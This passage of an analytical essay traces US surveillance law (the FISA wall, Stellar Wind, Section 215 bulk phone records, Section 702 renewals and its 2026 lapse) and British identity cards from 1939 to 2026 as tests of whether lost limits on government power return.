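The only party to the case had won, so nobody had a right to appeal. The ACLU's *Petition for Leave to Intervene and Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court to let civil liberties groups, Arab American groups and defense lawyers appeal anyway. The Court refused in March 2003.

Section 218 was due to expire at the end of 2005. The Court of Review had mentioned the Patriot Act's expiry dates among the law's safeguards. Congress extended the deadline twice, by a few weeks each time, and made Section 218 permanent in March 2006. It kept expiry dates on a few other powers, including one over business records.

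The most successful challenge came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched his fingerprint to one from the Madrid train bombings, secretly searched his home and office under FISA, and jailed him for two weeks. The government apologized and paid him $2 million, but the settlement let him keep contesting the law. In 2007 a federal judge ruled that the "significant purpose" test violated the Fourth Amendment. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2009 without deciding whether it was correct, holding that the settlement left Mayfield nothing more to gain from the lawsuit. Appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia upheld the test in terrorism cases in 2010 and 2011.

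### The civil liberties case

Critics argue that the government can now imprison people with evidence gathered under an easier standard. In its brief to the Court of Review, the NACDL argued that the Constitution forbids using that standard when prosecution is the main aim. The court replied that FISA's standard is not much easier in the respects that matter. The activities that make an American a foreign agent are generally crimes, and FISA requires proof of a link to a foreign power, which a criminal wiretap does not.

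The court's reply is fairly strong for terrorism but weaker for spying, where the government only has to show activities that "may involve" a crime. It also does little to answer the objection about secrecy. Defendants who cannot read an application cannot point out its mistakes, and the 75 flawed applications suggest mistakes were common. A judge can review the papers in private but may not know which facts are wrong.

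It is harder to establish whether prosecutors have often used FISA to avoid the stricter rules. The surveillance court approved 934 applications in 2001 and 1,724 in 2003, according to the Justice Department's reports to Congress. Much of that increase must have come from the surge in terrorism investigations. Because the applications are secret, outsiders cannot count the cases in which a criminal wiretap would have been possible.

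### Why nobody rebuilt it

The wall inside the Justice Department is gone, and the purpose rule in FISA survives in a much weaker form. Neither has been restored to its earlier strength in 25 years, so this case supports the ratchet thesis more strongly than the wartime controls do. But the wall in its strictest form was only a few years old in 2001, and some of what disappeared was a misunderstanding of Reno's rules that hardly anyone would have defended. The government might also have relaxed the wall without a crisis, since three official reports between 1999 and 2001 had criticized the lack of information sharing. However, every attempt at reform before the attacks had stalled, and Grewe doubts that real change was possible while the surveillance court opposed it.

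According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information*, the barriers grew out of a determination to keep the government from spying on Americans. By 2001 the scandals behind that determination were a generation old, while the story of the angry *Cole* investigator was new and easy to understand. Any official who proposed a new wall would have risked blame for the next attack. Most of the people it would have protected did not know the FBI was listening to them, so they could not campaign for it. Later disputes about the FBI's use of intelligence mostly concerned its searches of data collected under Section 702, a separate power.

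After the attacks, the FBI also merged its separate case categories for terrorism intelligence and terrorism crimes. The 2006 law that made Section 218 permanent created a National Security Division in the Justice Department. The division absorbed the intelligence policy office and put its lawyers under the same assistant attorney general as the department's terrorism and espionage prosecutors.

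## Phone records and Section 702: two surveillance powers with expiry dates

On 4 October 2001, three weeks before he signed the Patriot Act, President George W. Bush secretly told the NSA to collect communications in ways that FISA did not allow. Courts and Congress later gave the main parts of this program a legal basis, and two of the resulting powers had expiry dates. Section 215 of the Patriot Act became the basis for collecting the phone records of millions of Americans not suspected of any wrongdoing. Section 702 of FISA lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Both powers have now expired, though collection under Section 702 continues.

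### Stellar Wind

Under Bush's program, codenamed Stellar Wind, the NSA could listen to international calls and read international emails without a court order if it believed someone on either end had links to terrorism. It also gathered records of phone calls and internet messages in bulk, including domestic ones. These records, called metadata, show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

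Each of Bush's authorizations lasted about 45 days, and he issued around forty of them. Each renewal required a new assessment of the terrorist threat and the attorney general's signature. For more than two years these requirements restrained the program very little, because the same few people approved it each time. In March 2004, new lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that part of the program was illegal. White House officials took the papers to Attorney General John Ashcroft's hospital bed, and he refused to sign. Bush renewed the program anyway, then gave way on some points when Ashcroft's deputy, James Comey, and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk, but less than four months later, in July, the surveillance court approved the same collection under a part of FISA meant for devices that record dialed numbers.

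*The New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, and the administration moved the rest of the program under the court. The same judge approved the bulk collection of phone records in May 2006 and the wiretaps in January 2007. That spring a second judge read FISA more strictly, and the administration went to Congress. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a six-month substitute for individual court orders. In July 2008 it replaced that law with the FISA Amendments Act, which created Section 702. The new act also shielded phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help, which weakened the incentive Congress had given them in 1978 to insist on proper legal authorization.

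The government therefore set aside FISA's limit in secret, and over the next seven years judges and legislators changed the law to fit much of what the NSA was already doing. They did add yearly court review and rules for handling Americans' messages. Congress also had a reason to revise FISA that was unrelated to the attacks. Many foreigners now kept their email with American companies, and the government needed an individual order to get a Pakistani's messages from a server in California, even if they were all to people in Yemen. Congress might have passed something like Section 702 without a crisis, but it is much harder to imagine it openly approving a government database of everyone's phone calls.

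### Bulk collection under Section 215

Section 215 let the FBI ask the surveillance court to make a business hand over records for an investigation of terrorism or spying. From 2006 the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant. A rental company's file on a suspect who had rented a van would clearly qualify. The government persuaded the court that nearly all of a phone company's call records were relevant too, because the NSA could not know in advance which calls would connect one suspect to another.

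Every day the companies sent the NSA the numbers on both ends of their customers' calls, with the time and length of each. The NSA kept these records for five years. An analyst could search for a number only on reasonable suspicion that it had links to a terrorist group. But the results covered that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number has 75 new contacts, the third step takes in 75 × 75 × 75, or about 422,000 numbers. The NSA searched for fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012, but those searches could have returned the records of many millions of people.

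The NSA also broke the court's rules. Until early 2009, it compared each day's records with an alert list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met the standard of suspicion. In response, the court required the NSA to get its approval for searches, a requirement that lasted several months.

The expiry dates forced Congress to vote on renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, but few members understood what they were renewing, because the court's interpretation was secret. The administration wrote a classified explanation for members, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House, which had dozens of new members.

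### How the phone records program ended

In June 2013 *The Guardian* published a court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then examined the cases that the government counted as successes for the phone records program. In January 2014 it reported that it had found none in which the program made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to Somali militants, but the board thought the FBI might have found him without it.

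Three of the board's five members also concluded that the program was illegal. The other two disagreed, and thought that whether the program had foiled plots was too narrow a test, since the records might help investigators quickly rule out an American connection after an attack abroad. That is a real benefit, but the FBI could have got much of it by asking the phone companies for the records of particular numbers.

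In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. The government argued that Congress had approved its interpretation by renewing the law, but the judges rejected this because most members of Congress and the public had been unable to see that interpretation. They did not decide whether the program violated the Constitution, and they left it running for the moment because Section 215 was about to expire.

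The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, after senators failed to agree on an extension. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived it with a ban on bulk collection. Phone companies would keep the records, and the government needed a court order based on a specific search term to get them, with results limited to two steps of contact from that term. The act also let the surveillance court hear from outside lawyers who could argue against the government. The NSA had six months to change over, so the court let bulk collection resume until late November.

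The replacement was smaller in principle, but in 2018 the NSA received more than 434 million call records, many of them duplicates, with only 11 targets. That year it announced that companies had been sending records it had no right to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it deleted everything it had collected under the program since 2015. It stopped using the program in early 2019. The oversight board later put the cost at about $100 million over four years and found that the program had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

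In August 2019 Dan Coats, the departing director of national intelligence, still asked Congress to renew the authority permanently in case it became useful again. The House passed a renewal in March 2020, just before Section 215 expired on the 15th, and the Senate passed a different version in May. President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders gave up on the renewal.

Despite the 2020 lapse, the FBI may still use Section 215 for investigations and suspected crimes that began before the deadline. Investigations of groups such as al-Qaeda can stay open for decades, so this exception could last a long time. For newer cases, the FBI went back to a narrower provision from before 2001 that covers hotels, vehicle rental, storage and transport companies.

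The limit on collecting phone records was lifted in 2001, and Congress restored most of it between 2015 and 2020. The ban on bulk collection is still in force and the NSA has closed the replacement program, so this is another case against the strong version of the ratchet thesis. But the limit was easier to restore because the program had produced so little useful intelligence. Agencies can also still buy some records about Americans from commercial data brokers without court approval.

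### How Section 702 works

Section 702 covers the content of messages as well as metadata. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that describes the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' messages and searching the results. If the surveillance court approves the certification and its rules, the agencies can order American companies to help for up to a year. The agencies choose the targets themselves, whereas the 1978 law required a judge to find probable cause for each one.

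A target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to have foreign intelligence. The agency does not have to suspect the target of wrongdoing. The number of targets grew from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025, according to government estimates. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the website anoni.net, reports the 2025 figure.

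Suppose the NSA targets an engineer in Karachi who has a cousin in Chicago. The agency isn't allowed to target the engineer as a pretext for reading the cousin's emails, but it will collect whatever the two write to each other. An FBI agent can later search for the cousin's email address and read those emails without a warrant. The FBI received data on only about 3 percent of targets in 2022, because it gets data only on targets relevant to its own full investigations.

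The government defends these searches by saying that it has already collected the messages lawfully and that agents often need them quickly, for instance to warn a company that foreign hackers have attacked it. It makes stronger claims for the program as a whole than it ever made for the phone records program. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January 2026 that officials credited Section 702 with helping to disrupt terrorist attacks and trace Chinese hackers, according to Michigan Public's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026). The oversight board, which had strongly criticized the phone program, also concluded in 2014 that Section 702 was valuable.

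Opponents answer that the FBI would have needed a warrant to wiretap the cousin, and that collecting the messages through the engineer should not remove that protection. The government collected the messages for foreign intelligence, but the FBI might search them for another purpose. Opponents can cite a court opinion released in 2023, which described how agents had improperly searched for people they connected with the Capitol riot of January 2021, for protesters arrested after the police killing of George Floyd, and for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that such searches generally require a warrant. Other courts had viewed the government's practice more favorably.

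### The renewals of 2012, 2018 and 2024

Congress renewed Section 702 for five years in December 2012 without changing it. Snowden's leaks had made the program famous by the next deadline, but the January 2018 renewal ran for almost six years and added only a narrow warrant rule. It required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in criminal investigations unrelated to national security. By 2023 the FBI had never obtained such an order, although it had read results in some cases that required one.

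The renewal due at the end of 2023 was harder. Congress used that year's defense bill to push the deadline back to April 2024. A House amendment to require a warrant for searches for Americans failed in a 212–212 tie. The final law renewed Section 702 for only two years. It required a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches for Americans and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It also widened the range of companies that the government could order to help. Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow that wording, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, complains that the final defense bill of 2024 left out the fix.

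The FBI's published counts show a steep fall in searches for Americans.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Almost 3 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | About 57,000 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figure for 2021 is misleading by itself, because well over half of those searches came from one investigation of attempts to hack critical infrastructure. Most of the fall also came before the 2024 law. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its systems so that agents no longer searched Section 702 data by default, and it began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The law may have contributed to the drop from 57,000 to 5,518, but nobody can say how many searches there would have been without it. It also made several of the FBI's internal rules harder to abandon.

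People disagree about whether the drop in searches shows that the reforms worked. Preston Marquis argued in Lawfare that they had succeeded and might persuade Congress to renew the law unchanged (Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*). For critics, the remaining searches would still include some that a judge would have refused. POGO, a watchdog group, says that a secret court opinion from March 2026 reportedly describes new improper searches by the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. The administration has not published the opinion, so outsiders cannot tell whether these were a few mistakes or a larger failure of the 2024 rules.

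### The lapse of June 2026

The two-year renewal ran out on 20 April 2026. Trump, who in 2024 had told Congress to "KILL FISA", now wanted the law renewed unchanged. Roll Call reported that in mid-April, 20 House Republicans joined nearly all Democrats to block a procedural vote on an 18-month renewal. Congress passed a ten-day extension. On 29 April the House approved a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026). The next day both chambers agreed to another 45 days, with the House voting 261 to 111.

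In return for that extension, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and longtime campaigner against warrantless searches, got the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to ask the administration to release the secret March opinion within 15 days. The administration missed the deadline.

By early June the two parties seemed close to a three-year renewal with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence (DNI). Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance regulator, had no national security background and was known for using that job to attack people the president regarded as enemies. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said there was nothing to discuss until Trump dropped him. Even John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said the country did not need "a weaponized DNI". Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has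 lapsed* (2026) says the deal was far from certain, but that it collapsed after the appointment.

On 11 June the House voted on an extension to 2 July, which would have given Trump three weeks to find someone else. The extension failed, 198 to 218. Nineteen Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026). Later that day Trump nominated a federal prosecutor, Jay Clayton, as permanent director, but said Pulte would still serve "for a short while". Both chambers left Washington, and Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June.

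The NSA did not have to stop collecting. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the 2008 act keeps any existing order or directive in effect until its own expiry date. The surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, a month before the original deadline. The Brennan Center, a legal policy group that supports a warrant requirement, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law expired.

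The main danger to the program was that a company might refuse to help, but the law still protects companies from lawsuits if they obey an existing directive, and they risk a fine of $250,000 a day if they do not. Some companies hesitated to take on new surveillance when the Protect America Act lapsed in February 2008, and officials told Congress that they had lost intelligence as a result. The companies soon agreed to cooperate, and later that year the surveillance court ruled that directives issued before the lapse still bound them. Glenn Gerstell, another former NSA general counsel, said in June that the new lapse was "clearly" not a horrific risk, though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid.

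Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was more alarmed, saying after the lapse that the threat level was the highest it had ever been, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *From Record-Breaking Shutdowns to Blocking FISA and the NDAA*. The expiry seems unlikely to have caused this, since the NSA was still collecting. A gap next March would be more serious because, without a new law, the government would need an individual order for most targets whose messages it wanted to collect inside the United States. It could not easily write applications for hundreds of thousands of targets.

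### The defense bill and the position in December

After Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, Jim Himes, a supporter of the program who is likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee next year, urged Republicans to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met in January. Otherwise, he said, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Himes had warned earlier in the year that if a bomb went off in Grand Central Station while Section 702 was lapsed, he would have little doubt about the cause (IAPP).

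Republican Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Members rarely vote against that bill, so a disputed measure inside it is less likely to fail. More than 25 civil society groups objected on 12 November that this would avoid a proper debate. Their letter also asked for a warrant requirement and a ban on agencies buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform.

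This year's defense bill is a less reliable vehicle for Section 702 than usual. The House passed it in July by only 216 votes to 212, and most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier. By mid-November, negotiators from the two chambers had not settled whether to include Section 702. Congress had still not restored the law by early December, and collection was continuing under the March certification.

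### Privacy or distrust

The two votes on short extensions suggest that Pulte's appointment mattered a great deal, although Republican leaders say the Democrats used it as an excuse. On 30 April, 261 members voted for an extension without reforms, and six weeks later only 198 did. The appointment was the largest change between the votes, though some members may also have tired of extensions or resented the administration's failure to release the court opinion.

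The House rules let the Democrats block the bill on 11 June, because Republican leaders had brought it up under a fast procedure that required two-thirds of those voting, or 278 votes. Even if all 19 Republican opponents had switched sides, the bill would have had only 217 votes, which was a majority but 61 short of two-thirds. Leaders could have used the ordinary procedure, but that usually requires the majority party to win a preliminary vote without help from the other side, and 20 Republicans had helped to defeat a vote of that kind in April.

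The law depended on a three-week extension because of privacy objections. Republicans who wanted a warrant requirement had blocked a long renewal before anyone mentioned Pulte. If Pulte had been the only obstacle, Congress should have renewed the law soon after the Senate confirmed Clayton, but it did not. In a statement reported in Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026), Democratic leaders cited both the lack of reforms and the fear that Pulte would search government databases for material on Trump's opponents.

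For many Democrats the two concerns were hard to separate. CQ-Roll Call (2026) reported that some who had voted for the 2024 renewal already opposed an unchanged one in April, because they believed the administration had weakened oversight and would use sensitive data politically. In January 2025 Trump had removed the three Democratic members of the oversight board, leaving it without a quorum. These lawmakers had thought the FBI's internal approvals adequate in 2024, when their own party held the White House, but a warrant requirement matters more to people who distrust the officials doing the searches.

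So the dispute over privacy made the law vulnerable, and the Pulte appointment probably caused it to lapse in June. Without Pulte, Congress would most likely have passed either the three-year compromise or another extension. The lapse is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting turn against surveillance than it first appears. Himes and Warner opposed renewal in June but wanted it in November, although Congress had passed no new protections.

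### What an expiry date does

Because Section 702 had an expiry date, in June its critics only had to stop a bill from passing, rather than find enough votes to repeal the law over a veto. The deadlines also gave them bargaining power to seek concessions, including the release of the court opinion.

The record since 2008 is mixed, however.

| Deadline | What Congress did | What the government could still do |
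|---|---|---|
| Protect America Act, February 2008 | Let it lapse, then passed a broader replacement in July | Use existing authorizations for up to a year |
| Section 702, December 2012 | Renewed it unchanged for five years | Everything it had done before |
| Section 215, June 2015 | Let it lapse for a day, then banned bulk collection | Collect in bulk for about five more months |
| Section 702, December 2017 | Renewed it for six years after a short extension | Almost everything it had done before |
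| Section 215, March 2020 | Let it lapse | Use it in older investigations |
| Section 702, December 2023 | Renewed it for two years after an extension of four months | Order more kinds of company to help, under stricter search rules |
| Section 702, April 2026 | Let it lapse after two extensions | Collect until March 2027 |

In every lapse, a clause in the law let the government keep using the power for a time. These clauses are sensible, since surveillance of a dangerous group should not stop mid-investigation because the Senate has adjourned. But they also relieve the pressure the deadline creates. Under Section 702, the officials who want the power can influence how long it outlasts the law, because they decide when to apply for the yearly certification. In both 2024 and 2026, the court approved a new certification shortly before the law was due to expire. A statute that let an agency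 use a secured AI model until a certain date would raise the same problem if the agency could obtain a year's access on the last day.

On 6 June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. The EFF, a digital rights group, expects the government to rely on Executive Order 12333, a 1981 directive that governs most intelligence collection abroad. Under that order the NSA can collect a great deal outside the country without the surveillance court's approval, but it cannot order an American company to hand over messages stored in the United States.

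A sunset seems to work best when members of Congress know how the government uses the power and a determined group wants to change it. Congress renewed Section 215 twice while the phone records program was secret, then restricted it at the first deadline after the leak. Each renewal of Section 702 after 2012 added some restriction, and the intervals between deadlines shortened after 2018. But the 2024 renewal also extended the power to more companies, and the number of targets kept rising.

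FISA used to require a separate order for each target, but Congress relaxed that rule in 2007. For the moment the rule is partly back in law but not in practice, so Congress has not yet restored the limit. That could change on 17 March 2027, when the court's certification expires and the Democrats will control both chambers.

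## British identity cards, 1939 to 1952

The identity card that the British government issued in 1939 was a much more open use of power than the NSA's collection of telegrams and phone records, which most of the people affected never knew about. Every civilian had a card and had to show it when a policeman asked. Before the war, people in Britain could go about without papers. Parliament ended that freedom within days of the outbreak of war, and ministers restored it in February 1952, six and a half years after the fighting stopped.

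### What Parliament agreed to

The House of Commons debated the National Registration Bill on 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war. Walter Elliot, the minister of health, said the latest population figures came from the 1931 census. According to Hansard (1939), the official record of Parliament, he wanted a register that would show what labor was available, help distribute food and keep evacuated children in touch with their parents. One Labour member worried that people would be afraid to meet officials in the street. Herbert Williams, a Conservative, called much of the plan "unadulterated nonsense" but said he would not vote against any government measure at such a time.

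The House of Lords passed the bill in a single sitting the next day. The Duke of Devonshire, speaking for the government, said that only a uniformed constable would have the right to demand a card in the street. But he also said that the register would be there "for use in whatever way circumstances may make necessary" (Hansard, 1939). Agar's *Identity cards in Britain* lists national service, national security and rationing as the three official purposes, but Devonshire's wording allowed for almost any other.

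### From ration books to 39 agencies

Britain had tried a national register once before, in 1915, when the government registered the adult population to find out how many men could still be sent to fight. Ministers lost interest once they had a figure, 1,413,900 for England and Wales, and people mislaid their cards or left them in drawers. Sylvanus Vivian, who designed the second system as registrar-general, had watched this happen and concluded that a card with little use of its own needed a "parasitic vitality", drawn from institutions that people depended on. Other officials were close to despair. Agar (2001), in *A tool to fight bigamy, not terrorism*, quotes one who told the registrar-general that the answer was to brand everyone on the left arm during vaccination.

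Vivian linked the identity card to food rationing. To get a new ration book, people took the old one and their identity card to a local food office. When someone moved house, the food office also sent the new address to the central register near Southport. Because people needed their rations, they kept their cards and kept the register up to date.

The card showed a name and address but no date of birth. An official who doubted the bearer's identity could ask for their date of birth and check the answer against the register. Vivian was proud of this check and resisted proposals to add a photograph.

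Eleven years after the act, 39 government agencies were using the records. People showed their cards to open savings accounts at the Post Office and to collect parcels. In northern England, workers who had changed jobs used them to claim holiday pay from their old employers. Officials were supposed to disclose information from the register only in cases of serious crime or national security, but Agar found they often granted requests about lesser matters. None of the new uses seemed important enough to oppose, and once the register existed, there was always an administrative argument for another.

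### Why the cards outlived the war

The 1915 act had applied during the war "and no longer", but the 1939 act would expire only when the government declared, by an Order in Council (a formal order that ministers make in the monarch's name), that the emergency behind it had ended. One Conservative MP said in 1939 that this clause was the only part of the bill he liked, because he expected it to end the act along with the war. But the clause was in effect the reverse of a sunset clause, because the act continued until ministers ended it.

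Ministers could also choose which emergency laws to end. Another 1939 emergency act, on the courts, had an identical clause. The Marquess of Reading, a Conservative peer, pointed out in a debate (Hansard, 1951) that the government had ended that act in October 1950 but kept identity cards, although both laws referred to the same emergency.

Some ministers in the postwar Labour government disliked identity cards. According to Statewatch's *Identity cards in the UK*, Aneurin Bevan, the minister of health, whose department was responsible for the register, said in 1947 that an internal passport was more objectionable than an external one. In 1950 the home secretary, Chuter Ede, called the card alien to the English way of life. But their departments had come to rely on the system. Bevan's National Health Service, which opened in 1948, used the identity numbers to index patients and to avoid paying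 doctors twice for the same person.

Lord Shepherd gave the government's best defense of the cards in the 1951 debate. The Cold War was getting worse and Britain was enlarging its conscript forces. Over two or three years, he said, the register had helped the military find about 10,000 men who had ignored their call-up. He argued that a register nobody updated would soon be useless, and that building a new one in an emergency would take about a year. He also said that rationing needed the cards. This was less convincing, because Britain had rationed sugar, butter and meat in the First World War without them.

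Civil servants calculated that the register cost £800,000 a year. Replacing some of its functions by other means would have cost £222,000, and they valued the services that nothing else could provide at £300,000 to £500,000, excluding the security service's uses, which they could not price. So even officials sympathetic to the register estimated that it lost between £78,000 and £278,000 a year. They kept it because setting it up again in a war would cost another £1 million. On those figures, it was worth keeping if a war was likely within about four to thirteen years, which was a plausible fear in 1951.

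### Willcock v Muckle

On 7 December 1950, Constable Harold Muckle stopped Clarence Willcock's car in Finchley, north London, and asked for his identity card. Willcock, a 54-year-old manager of a dry-cleaning firm and former Yorkshire magistrate, refused. According to The Independent, Muckle gave him a form requiring him to bring the card to a police station within 48 hours, and Willcock threw it on the pavement. Agar says that Muckle suspected him of speeding, but The Independent reports that the court records contain no evidence for suspecting any offense. Police orders required Muckle to ask every driver he stopped for a card, so he did not need to suspect an offense.

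By July 1951 the authorities had prosecuted only 61 people in the whole country for refusing to produce a card, three of them in London. The local magistrates convicted Willcock but gave him an absolute discharge, meaning no punishment. He appealed, arguing that the emergency was over and that the act had ended with it.

Seven judges heard the appeal, *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*, and ruled against him on 26 June 1951 because only a specific Order in Council could end the act, and ministers had not made one. But the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, approved of the discharge and criticized the police. He said that demanding cards from "all and sundry" was "wholly unreasonable", because Parliament had passed the act for security. He thought that using wartime laws this way after the war turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers and made them less willing to help the police. Another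 judge, Patrick Devlin, said it would be unfortunate if the public came to see the continuing emergency as a "statutory fiction" for prolonging old laws.

The criticism was not binding, but it had effects. Within a week the Metropolitan Police told its officers to demand cards only when absolutely necessary, for example when they suspected a serious crime or desertion, according to a written answer in Hansard (1951). In July the House of Lords passed Reading's motion calling the cards "unnecessary and oppressive". Goddard supported the motion and said that if departments needed such powers, they should ask Parliament for them. He also doubted that the cards prevented crime, and recalled a man who had defrauded the Post Office Savings Bank 84 times although every withdrawal required an identity card. Lord Chorley, who supported the government and thought the cards harmless, agreed that a new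 act would be better than a leftover wartime one.

The government did not give way, and in August the minister of health, Hilary Marquand, was still listing the cards' uses. When an MP asked whether the health service could not run without them, he replied that it was not impossible but that numbers were "enormously more convenient" (Hansard, 1951).

### The abolition of 1952

Labour lost the general election of October 1951 to Winston Churchill's Conservatives, who had promised to "set the people free". Even then, the new minister of health, Harry Crookshank, promised only a review. On 21 February 1952 he told the Commons that it was no longer necessary to make people carry and produce identity cards. Members cheered, according to *Identity cards and the ghost of Mr Willcock* (Stewart, 2006). Crookshank put the savings at about 1,500 staff and £500,000 (Hansard, 1952). The *National Registration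 Act 1939* expired on 22 May. By October the estimated saving for the financial year had risen to about £1 million, before subtracting about £150,000 a year for a separate health service register and some extra costs in other departments, for which Hansard (1952) gives no total.

The court case had turned an accepted nuisance into a public grievance, and the election then brought in ministers who had not spent six years defending the cards. Saving money was probably not the decisive reason for abolishing them, since Labour had kept them even though its own officials had found them poor value. Rationing had not ended either, as food was rationed until 1954. Agar doubts that its end would have led to the cards' abolition anyway, since the health service could have kept them in use.

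The limit on government power came back almost completely. People no longer had to carry a card or report a change of address. But the health service kept a central register of patients drawn from the wartime register, along with the old identity numbers, which doctors still had to write on their forms. Crookshank also noted that departments could find much of what they wanted in national insurance records. In Hansard's *patients identity numbers*, a Labour member asks whether the elaborate structure behind the cards has survived, and the minister denies it. He was right about the local offices, which had closed, but part of the index still existed.

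### The schemes of 2006 and 2025

The idea came back several times. According to *Have the UK's ID cards really played their last hand?* (Watson, 2011), Roy Jenkins rejected identity cards as a response to IRA terrorism in 1974, and Michael Howard's cabinet colleagues blocked his plan for them in 1995. David Blunkett, a Labour home secretary, announced a new national scheme in 2002. Many people saw it as a reaction to the attacks of September 11. Watson, who campaigned against the scheme, says the government did not make that argument in its official consultation, though he believes officials took advantage of the public's fear. At various times ministers also recommended cards as a remedy for underage drinking, identity theft, illegal working and benefit fraud.

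Under the Identity Cards Act 2006, anyone renewing a passport would have had to accept a card and lifelong registration in a central database, which would also have recorded when officials checked the card. The House of Lords rejected the legislation five times before accepting it. Researchers at the London School of Economics had estimated that the scheme would cost £10.6 billion to £19.2 billion over ten years. In 2007 the tax authority lost the records of every family claiming child benefit, which weakened the case for another large database. The Home Office also spent about four years on two designs that both failed. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had each promised to cancel the scheme, formed a government in 2010 and repealed the act that year. The few cards in circulation became invalid in January 2011, but long-term visitors from outside the European Union still had to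 hold biometric permits.

In September 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a national digital identity scheme, mainly to curb illegal migration and working. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it. In July 2026 a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, Starmer's incoming successor, said he would drop the plan and spend the money on needs such as the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). Employers must still check that new staff have the right to work. The new government said it would use the savings to cut tax on electricity bills, though SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) reports doubts that the projected £1.8 billion cost was ever fully funded. Burnham had defended identity cards as a junior Home Office minister in 2005, when he expected people to show them routinely for education,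 benefits and non-emergency health care.

### A restoration that held

This history seems to fit Higgs's ratchet only in part. Officials learned from one attempt to the next, as he would expect, and Vivian's second register was far more effective than the first. But Higgs also expects the public to accept similar measures sooner each time, and here the opposite seems to have happened. Opponents in 2006 could tell Willcock's story, and in 2025 millions objected before the government had issued anything. Since 1952 no government has managed to make the general population carry cards. After the old act expired, anyone who wanted them had to persuade Parliament again, and the one government that succeeded lost office before it could build the system.

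The case is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a lost limit on government power never returns. It gives the weaker version of the ratchet thesis some support up to 1952, because the limit returned late and the health service numbers remained. The later schemes are poor evidence for either version, because their supporters mostly wanted to solve peacetime problems such as illegal working and might have proposed cards even without the wartime register.

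The restoration has also depended more on politics than on law. In 1952, 2010 and 2026, new leaders dropped a scheme they had inherited and could present the decision as a break with an unpopular predecessor. If Labour had won in 1951, the cards might well have lasted years longer, because the court had confirmed that ministers alone could decide when the emergency was over. A firewall around an AI model would have the same weakness if its emergency exception lasted until the agency using that exception declared the danger over.

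### What difference it made that people could see the card

The telegram program ran for thirty years after the Second World War, while the identity card lasted less than seven. Part of the reason must be that Willcock knew what the policeman was asking for and could refuse, which gave him a case to take to court, though he lost. Nobody asked the senders of telegrams for anything. People whose messages an agency fed through a secured AI model would be in the same position as the senders.

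But the card was just as visible in 1946 as in 1951, and for most of that time little happened. Lord Mancroft, who wanted to abolish it, admitted that an official had asked for his only once. Another peer, who had never had to show his, guessed that more than 45 million people did not feel oppressed. The card became unpopular only after police routinely questioned motorists, one stubborn man resisted and an election approached. The government also had less to lose than the NSA did, since its own accountants thought the register was barely worth the money. Ration books were at least as visible as identity cards and much more annoying, but they lasted two years longer because both main parties still thought the country needed them.

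## Emergency powers law: Congress since 1976 and the states since 2020

British identity cards lasted until 1952 partly because only ministers could declare the wartime emergency over. For most of the twentieth century, American presidents had much the same power to decide when an emergency ended. Congress tried to take it away in 1976 and largely failed. After the Covid-19 pandemic, state legislatures tried to limit governors and health officials in the same way, and several succeeded within about a year.

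### Four old emergencies

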